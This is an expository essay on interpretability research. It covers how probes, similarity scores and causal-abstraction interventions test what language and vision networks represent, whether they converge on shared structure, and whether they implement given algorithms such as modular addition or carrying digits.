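Researchers can record and change any unit in an artificial network, which nobody can yet do with every neuron in a fly's brain. They have used this access to look for structure that nobody designed but that training produced. Many of the networks are language models, which learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text.

### Word vectors and colour terms

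In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig studied the vectors that a small language model had learned for individual words. They found that the step from one vector to another often corresponded to a relation between the words. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they calculated

$$v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{man}}+v_{\text{woman}}$$

and picked the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the same direction, which was "queen". They also wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Their best vectors gave the right word almost 40 percent of the time.

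The mapping from words to vectors would be a homomorphism if every pair of words in a given relation had vectors separated by the same step. The match is only partial, and the method makes it look better by excluding the three words in the analogy question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that without this exclusion, the nearest vector is usually one of those three words.

The structure comes from statistics of the text. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg analysed a closely related way of training word vectors. They showed that multiplying the vectors for two words approximates, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

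$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

This measures how much more often words $a$ and $b$ occur near each other than chance would predict.

Text statistics can reflect how colours look. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) started from 330 colour chips that 51 English speakers had named. Each chip has a position in a colour space where distance roughly measures how different two colours look. Using representational similarity analysis, the researchers compared the distances among colour terms in that space with the distances among the terms' vectors in language models trained only on text. The two sets matched significantly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the match improved in larger models, and that counting which colours occur together in photographs produced a similar arrangement.

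This is a partial second-order isomorphism between colour appearance and activation vectors. It doesn't suggest that the models see colours, because people who see colours wrote the text they were trained on.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations specify how far north a city is. We run the model on the names of many cities and record an activation vector $h$ for each. A linear probe is a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, chosen to bring

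$$w\cdot h+b$$

as close as possible to the cities' true latitudes. We then test it on cities that we left out.

A successful probe establishes an equation, since a stated rule applied to the activations gives the same value as a property of the world. But the rule is fitted, so if there are more activations per city than there are cities, a probe could match any numbers.

Testing on new examples removes much, but not all, of this danger. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict that. Since common words recur in the test sentences, a powerful probe can do well by memorising their labels. Simple and more complex probes both got about 97 percent of the parts of speech right, but the complex ones were also much better at predicting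 the arbitrary labels, so their success on parts of speech was weaker evidence about the network.

Control tasks can show that a probe's accuracy doesn't come entirely from what the probe itself learned, but not that the network uses the information the probe decodes. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

### A board, a map and a calendar

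Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The network received only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", and learned to predict a legal next move. After it trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. It did almost as well when the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of its training, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

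For each square, the researchers trained a probe to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and probes with a hidden layer only 1.7 percent. The probes with a hidden layer did far worse on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe read a different colour for one square, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. On average it made about 0.1 errors in listing that board's legal moves, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were left alone. This also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

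Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that the first probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and each prediction depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When they labelled squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were more than 99 percent accurate, and adding a single vector was enough to flip a square in the network's representation of the board.

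The Othello result gives an equation for each square, with good evidence that the network uses the values. This is close to the exploited correspondence Shea requires. It does not yet establish an isomorphism with the board's layout, because separate probes for C4 and C5 don't show that any relation between their vectors corresponds to the squares being adjacent.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of places and dates in Llama 2, a family of language models made by Meta. They ran the models on the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations. In the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places not used in the fitting. Similar probes accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in the years in which historical figures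 died. The probes were much less accurate for places within New York City.

A linear probe for latitude and longitude picks out a plane in the activation space on which places form a rough map of the world. But when Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on whole countries left out of the probes' training data, the errors grew considerably. Part of the original success may therefore come from information about which country a place is in, with Lyon, for example, being given a typical French latitude. The probes also don't show whether a model uses this map when someone asks for directions.

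### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal next turns, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations about 90 percent of the time. By the usual standards, the networks had learned the street map.

The researchers then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent. Routes that end at the same intersection should have the same possible continuations, and routes that end at different intersections should have different sets of them. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the predictions implied, it contained nonexistent streets that would have to pass over other streets. In the network trained on shortest routes, forcing a detour at about one turn in a hundred cut the share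 of valid routes from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds.

A network trained on random routes performed much better. Similarly, the network trained on random Othello games passed the consistency tests, but one trained on championship games did not. Championship games and shortest routes cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, so a network can predict them well without learning the rest.

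In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law of gravity. They trained it on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Its estimates were poor, and the formulas that best described them differed from one set of solar systems to another. None resembled Newton's law, by which the force falls with the square of the distance. They also retrained an Othello network to output boards, and found that it often confused different boards that allow the same legal moves.

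Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn, Surya Ganguli and Andreas Tolias replied in 2026 that a network can extend a planet's orbit without representing any force, because the orbit is an ellipse. Kepler did much the same before Newton. When they had the network output positions as continuous quantities and trained it on slightly noisy data, it fitted ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and they could read forces off its activations. The failure to represent forces therefore depends on how such networks are trained, but it still shows that a network can predict accurately without matching the structure that generates the data.

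### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers also compare networks with each other. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the reality behind them.

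Among 78 vision networks, those that performed better on a range of tasks represented images more similarly. To compare vision with language, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each picture they found the 10 other pictures with the nearest activation vectors, and for its caption the 10 nearest captions. They then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. In general, for $n$ items and $k$ neighbours, the score is

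$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$ in network $A$. The score rose as the language models got better at predicting text. The highest was 0.16, so on average the networks agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. By chance they would agree on about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement.

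They also gave a theoretical argument that extends the result about word vectors. Some networks learn to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. Under ideal conditions, the inner products of such a network's vectors equal pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. If each event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence, then events co-occur with the same frequency in both media. A vision network and a language model would then have the same inner products, so their representations would match perfectly.

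Real captions leave things out, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledged this, and found that agreement between networks increased with more detailed captions, as the argument implies. Such agreement does not establish that the networks match reality, because they might agree only because people with similar interests took the photographs and wrote the text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence "already overwhelming" but reports no consensus about what the networks are converging towards.

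### Correcting the similarity scores

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once. For each network, researchers subtract the average activation vector and put the inner products of every pair of items in a table, $K$. They then multiply the corresponding entries of the two tables, add them up and divide by the sizes of the tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

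The score is 1 if the tables are proportional.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size inflates such scores. With many units and few items, even unrelated sets of activations look similar. For 1,024 items and two networks of 4,096 units that output only independent noise, CKA would be about 0.8. The inflation is smaller in real networks, whose activations vary in far fewer independent ways. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly by luck. Larger networks can therefore seem to converge even if they don't.

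The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and calculate the highest score again. After many shuffles, the researchers find a threshold $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if the real score $s$ is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

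Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and how good the language models were fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to very short distances showed no agreement after calibration. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

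This correction can hide a genuine trend, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers where activity varies in the most independent ways, which may not be the layers that actually match, so the threshold can rise faster than the real score as models grow. In the first generation of Llama models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend kept its direction. Gröger and colleagues showed that the earlier evidence for global convergence was unreliable, but whether networks converge globally is still open.

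### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two differences. As a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common.

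After calibration, this score rose with network size, much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. concluded that networks converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

They then required the distances to agree. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{t}\right)$$

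where a smaller $t$ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10 percent, the link counts for 0.91 at $t=1$, for 0.39 at $t=0.1$ and for almost nothing at $t=0.01$. The neighbour scores fell to 86, 39 and 6 percent of their original values at these settings, and the spanning-tree scores were similar. The last figure is unsurprising, since nobody should expect two networks to agree on distances to within 1 percent. It is more telling that the advantage of larger networks shrank as the requirement became stricter.

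The claim about global structure needs qualifying because the tree scores mostly repeat the neighbour scores. Every spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues calculated that these links make up about 88 percent of those the vision and language models share. The models share more of the other links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that the number increases with model size.

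### Agreement on categories but not on details

A picture's ten nearest neighbors in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. In a collection that small, a vision network and a language model may both place one car near another because there are only a few cars. In a collection of millions, the vision network may place a car nearest to one at the same angle, while the language model may place its caption nearest to one about the same make.

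Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. With 1,024 pairs, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and those in a language model was 0.135. With 15 million, it was 0.008. The overlap fell partly because ten neighbours are a much smaller share of a larger collection, and it stayed stable when the researchers always compared the nearest 1 percent. But two vision networks, or two language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Two networks of the same kind can therefore agree on fine detail, though a vision network and a language model mostly don't.

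Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, Google's AI model, write captions of up to 500 words for pictures of many kinds of objects. Agreement stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, the correlation between the two tables of distances was only 51 to 58 percent of the correlation between two vision networks.

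They also reported that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the result depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, but at 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. The trend remained when the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. It didn't appear on a test of mathematics, which has less to do with how things look. With good captions, the overlap between vision and language networks exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between networks of the same kind.

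None of these tests found a strict isomorphism, which would give each item the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks and so an overlap of 1. The best-supported claim is that vision networks and language models have a partial second-order correspondence, in which broadly the same kinds of thing are represented as alike in both. The neighbour measure can't show that the distances match, because it would stay the same if one network's distances were stretched in any way that kept their order.

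### Moving a direction from one network to another

All of these scores compare activity that networks produce in response to the same items. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compared how activity affects a network's output. For each word, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. Across 23 language models from five families, the tables of angles between these directions had a width-corrected CKA of 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled.

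They then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's directions into another's, fitting it on some words and testing it on others. Between language models, the rotated directions changed the output 92 percent as effectively as directions from the best linear map of any kind. In another test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the activations of a model that answers questions about pictures. The second model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. That model had learned from both text and pictures, but rotated directions also worked in image classifiers that had never received any text, raising the score of the intended category above almost all others.

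A perfect rotation preserves every length and angle, so it would be the kind of isomorphism that the distance measures did not detect. The results are compatible because Murphy and Brostow compared directions for words, which mostly stand for broad categories, while Koepke and colleagues compared individual pictures. Steering can also work when the rotation is inexact, because a rotated direction can be well off the right one and still point more towards "elephant" than towards any other animal. The experiment still shows that part of the shared structure affects what the networks do.

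### Predicting brain activity from a network

Most comparisons of networks with brains use a fitted linear map. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or a monkey. For each neuron, or each small volume of brain in a scan, they find weights that convert the network's activation vector into the measured response. They then use these weights to predict responses to new pictures.

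Responses to the same picture vary, so even a perfect model couldn't predict a measurement exactly. Suppose two sets of responses to the same pictures have a correlation of 0.64. A perfect prediction of the repeatable part would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ with either set. If a network's prediction has a correlation of 0.6, its noise-corrected score is $0.6/0.8=0.75$. Squaring this gives 0.56, the share of the explainable variation that the network accounts for.

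Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. A network trained to recognise objects accounted for about 49 percent of the explainable variation in these recordings, without having been trained on neural data. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best model accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in some data sets.

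Such a score can sound more impressive than it is, because the explainable part is small if the measurements are very noisy. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) also found that researchers using one popular dataset had put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so measurements taken close together in time are alike whatever the person reads. A simple model that used only this closeness in time did better than the language models.

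More recent studies avoid some of these problems. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted a map from a language model to the brain activity of five people who read 1,000 sentences. They used the map to pick new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses in language areas, then scanned different people reading them. Compared with responses to ordinary sentences, responses were about 86 percent higher for the sentences picked to produce strong responses and about 98 percent lower for those picked to produce weak ones. An equation that works for new people and for sentences chosen to be extreme is much better evidence than a high score on sentences similar to those used to fit it.

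Adrien Doerig, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. They gave written captions of the photographs to a language model, and its activation vectors predicted activity in the people's visual cortex. Vision networks trained to produce those vectors from the photographs matched the brain better than many leading networks trained on far more images. This suggests that human vision has some of the structure that vision networks and language models share.

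*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) takes the Platonic hypothesis to predict that larger models should match brains better. Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found this trend in 2023 in models with up to 30 billion weights. But larger models also have more activations with which to fit the brain data. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2025 that size no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched brains once they compared equal numbers of activations.

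A fitted map also predicts in only one direction. If a network contains everything a brain area contains and much more, it can still predict the area perfectly, because the map's weights can ignore the rest. In 2025 Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the comparison and found that neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex predicted the units of vision networks much less well than the networks predicted the neurons. An isomorphism would have to hold in both directions. The evidence so far supports equations between some network activity and some brain activity, and at most a partial correspondence of structure.

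## Whether a network carries out a given algorithm, 2021 to 2026

Probes and similarity scores can show what information a network's activations contain, but not the steps the network takes from input to answer. Researchers test claims about those steps using causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2021. On this approach, a network carries out an algorithm if each variable of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.

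Showing that a network carries out a given algorithm is the closest thing to a reduction in the study of artificial networks. The algorithm is the less basic description, and the mapping from its variables to activations plays the role of Nagel's bridge laws. The main difference from Nagel's account is that researchers usually test the match on examples instead of deriving the algorithm from the network's weights.

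### Swapping a carried digit

People learn at school to add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, carrying 1 if the result is more than 9, and then adding the tens. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, they add up to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If someone works out 27 + 64 but uses the carry from 18 + 11, the tens digit is one lower and the answer is 81.

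Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use these sums to illustrate how to test whether a language model adds in this way:

1. Run the model on 18 + 11 and record the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
2. Run it on 27 + 64, and replace the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Let the model finish. If those activations hold the carry, it should answer 81.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The sum that supplies the activations is the source, and the sum that receives them is the base. After many such swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy is the share in which the network and the algorithm agree:

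$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[N(b_i,s_i)=A(b_i,s_i)\right]$$

Here $N(b_i,s_i)$ is the network's answer after a swap from source $s_i$ into base $b_i$, $A(b_i,s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A network that gives the algorithm's answer for 870 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.87.

The score is weaker evidence than it seems if many of the pairs have the same carry. For those pairs, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so swapping activations that have no effect would also give the right result. If half the pairs are like this, swapping such activations would score 0.5.

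Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general condition for a perfect match:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Many activation vectors can translate into the same value, so $\tau$ is a homomorphism but need not be an isomorphism.

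Geiger and his co-authors describe a small network, with weights they set by hand, that meets the condition exactly. It receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and computes whether testing the first two for equality gives the same result as testing the last two. One unit holds the first digit minus the second, and another holds the second minus the first, with negative values replaced by zero. The first two digits are equal if and only if these units have the same activation, so the pair carries the result of the first test.

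Given 1, 1, 0, 1, the network answers "no", because the first two digits match but the last two don't. If we replace the activations of those two units with the ones from a run that started with 1, 0, neither pair counts as matching, so the two comparisons agree and the network answers "yes". The algorithm gives the same answer after the same change.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own separate units. Researchers therefore fit an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the variable. They adjust the map so that swapping those numbers between two inputs gives the expected answer as often as possible, then measure how often it does so on new pairs of inputs. The map can be a rotation or a much more complicated function.

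### Modular addition

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm a small network used, largely from its weights. They had trained the network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock face add in a similar way, so that eight hours after nine o'clock is five o'clock. The training set was 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network only memorised these, but after much more training it could add the others too.

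The network had learned to place each number $a$ on several circles, as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Each circle had its own value of $w$, which was $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. The network then combined two numbers with a standard identity:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network gave each possible answer $c$ a score that rose with $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 of the maximum. But a wrong answer that is close on one circle is far away on another, so adding the scores from all the circles separates the right answer more clearly from the wrong ones.

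The researchers found the circles in the weights and traced the products of sines and cosines through later parts of the network. Removing any one of the five main circles from the computation lowered performance, but removing other frequencies did not. This comes closer to Nagel's model than a high score from a fitted map does, because the algorithm approximately follows from what the weights do.

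Later that year Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas found that other networks add differently. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts numbers on circles, but it averages the two points. On a twelve-hour clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270, so their midpoint is at 255 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 510 degrees, which is the same as 150 degrees, or five o'clock.

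This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The network needs other circles for those cases. Its scores therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, through a factor of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, whereas the Clock's scores don't. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two kinds of network apart. They also found networks running several imperfect versions in parallel.

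The Clock and the Pizza are a clearer example of multiple realization than most cases in animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites Zhong and colleagues for the general point that success at a task doesn't reveal the method.

### One algorithm or several?

In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that all these networks share one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders from dividing a number below 15 by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify it. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows down the answer, and together the circles leave only one candidate.

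Both claims could be true, because the Clock and the Pizza might differ in how they combine two points on one circle but agree in how they combine the results from several circles. As with hunger in people and octopuses, whether they count as the same depends on how finely we describe them. Some of McCracken's group later argued that the two kinds of network have geometrically equivalent representations even within a single circle, if we consider all the neurons involved together. If that is right, the difference Zhong and colleagues found is smaller than it seemed.

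Williams and colleagues think researchers shouldn't assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists treat a neuron as a simple part when explaining a reflex, but as a complicated mechanism when explaining how cells fire. They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the researcher's purpose. This is sensible for choosing between descriptions at different levels, but whether a network multiplies sines and cosines at a given level doesn't depend on the researcher's purpose.

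In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare two networks without first identifying the algorithm of either. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They make variants of a network that use the same algorithm by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task. If two networks share an algorithm, the first network's variants should be no more similar to it than to the second network. The score is 1 if similarity to the variants can't separate the two networks and 0 if it always can.

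They first tried this on 600 small networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network decided whether a list contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

Sun and Toneva then used language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models and the research group EleutherAI's Pythia models do this with different circuits (sets of connected parts). The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This supports multiple realization in language models, though two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more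 than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

### Can a rock run any program?

Putnam raised a more basic worry in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He had earlier proposed that mental states are computational states, but now argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. If so, saying that a brain carries out such a computation tells us nothing about the brain.

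Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock lying in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute, $p_1$, then $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$. If we define A as "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and B as "$p_2$ or $p_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. In the early 1990s, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

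David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a mapping covers only what actually happened, while a program also determines what would have happened from a different state or with a different input. If someone had put the rock in the shade, its state would have been outside the list, and the mapping doesn't specify what would have come next.

This isn't quite enough. Putnam had also argued that we can map any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs onto every simple program with the same outputs. Chalmers agreed that this works if the system keeps a record of its inputs, since we can match each record to whatever state the program requires. He therefore described programs whose states have several components. To carry out such a program, a system must have a separate part for each component, with the parts affecting one another as the components do. Geiger and colleagues start from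 this answer and use causal abstraction to make the requirement precise.

### What unrestricted alignment maps can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction has the same problem if the alignment map can be any invertible function. In that case, any network that solves a task maps perfectly onto any algorithm for the task. They make five assumptions:

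1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs or by earlier such swaps. Sutter and colleagues argue that its assumptions are reasonable. For example, they prove that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly represents different inputs differently, if one ignores rounding.

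The theorem holds because each input produces a different activation vector, which identifies that input. An unrestricted map can use the vector to look up the input and assign the algorithm's variables the values they should have. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation vector that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore do the algorithm's computation itself, as long as the network gives distinct inputs distinct activations and its output depends on the vectors put back into it.

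The theorem resembles Putnam's original argument but goes further in some respects:

| | Putnam's argument about rocks | The theorem about networks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any ordinary physical system | Networks that meet the five assumptions |
| What they match | Any simple program without inputs | Any algorithm for the task that the network solves |
| Cases covered | The one sequence of states that occurred | Every input, and every swap of values that inputs can produce |
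| Freedom in the mapping | Any grouping of physical states | Any invertible function of each layer's activations |

Putnam's mapping fails if something different happens to the rock. The theorem's mapping also works for different inputs and a large family of interventions, so requiring a mapping to hold in counterfactual cases doesn't exclude it. The theorem is closer to Putnam's claim about systems with the right behaviour, since its second assumption requires a record of the inputs and its fifth requires the outputs to be right.

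Chalmers's further requirement of separate parts would exclude a match made by an unrestricted map, because such a map can mix together all the units in a layer. But requiring each variable to have its own units would also exclude networks that spread a variable over many shared units, as most researchers think trained networks do. Newman raised a similar difficulty for structure, where a match also means little unless something limits how we may choose it.

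### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second one in the sentence, and it outputs the other name.

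The maps reached a score of 100 percent on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption is false for those models, but the experiment covered only one algorithm, while the theorem covers every algorithm. The maps also gave good matches for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complicated nonlinear map scored nearly 100 percent at every stage of training, and even before training started, so its score did not measure what the model had learned. Simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

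We therefore seem to learn more about a network from how simple a map can be than from whether some map exists. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitive but couldn't justify it formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a different problem, which also affects linear maps. Suppose a language model correctly writes "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter is". Someone proposes that it follows an absurd rule in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". No intervention should support this proposal.

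We can now add one neuron to the model. Its value is −1 if the subject is male and 1 if the subject is female, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction in its state space that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can treat the direction halfway between this one and the neuron's, at 45 degrees to each, as a single variable.

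In an invented example, the first coordinate represents the extra neuron and the second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones "are". The sentence about the man is at (−1, −0.5) and the sentence about the woman is at (1, −0.5), so both get "is". Copying the woman's position along the diagonal into the man's sentence adds 1 to both coordinates and moves it to (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are".

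The extra neuron still affects nothing, but the swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb. This happens because the map uses the neuron's value to determine when to shift the network's activity along the direction that does control the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs into groups, another controls the output, and the inputs within each group are close enough together relative to the gap to be crossed. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

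In their first experiment, they looked for this absurd rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. They applied a rotation, then a linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates. After they copied one of these coordinates from a sentence with a female subject, the model became much more likely to choose a plural verb. Because no competent model should use the rule, the intervention's success had to come from the map.

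The second experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis was plausible. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 percent of two-digit sums right. An established benchmark included the hypothesis that models like it use a carry variable, but searches using rotations had not found one in this model. The search using the slightly more flexible map did find one, and the swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 could now have the expected effect.

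To see why, the researchers moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with a carry lay apart from sums without one along one direction. Moving activations along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10, but the original sums all lay in the middle, where the answer didn't change. For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of map to subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb forms.

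They also removed the whole plane from the model's activations during addition. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. If the model relied on the plane to carry digits, it should have made many more mistakes. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the researchers could also link the presence of a carry to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which no rule for carrying predicts.

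These results show that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for implementing it, even if the alignment map is linear. The model might still store a carry variable in a nonlinear form.

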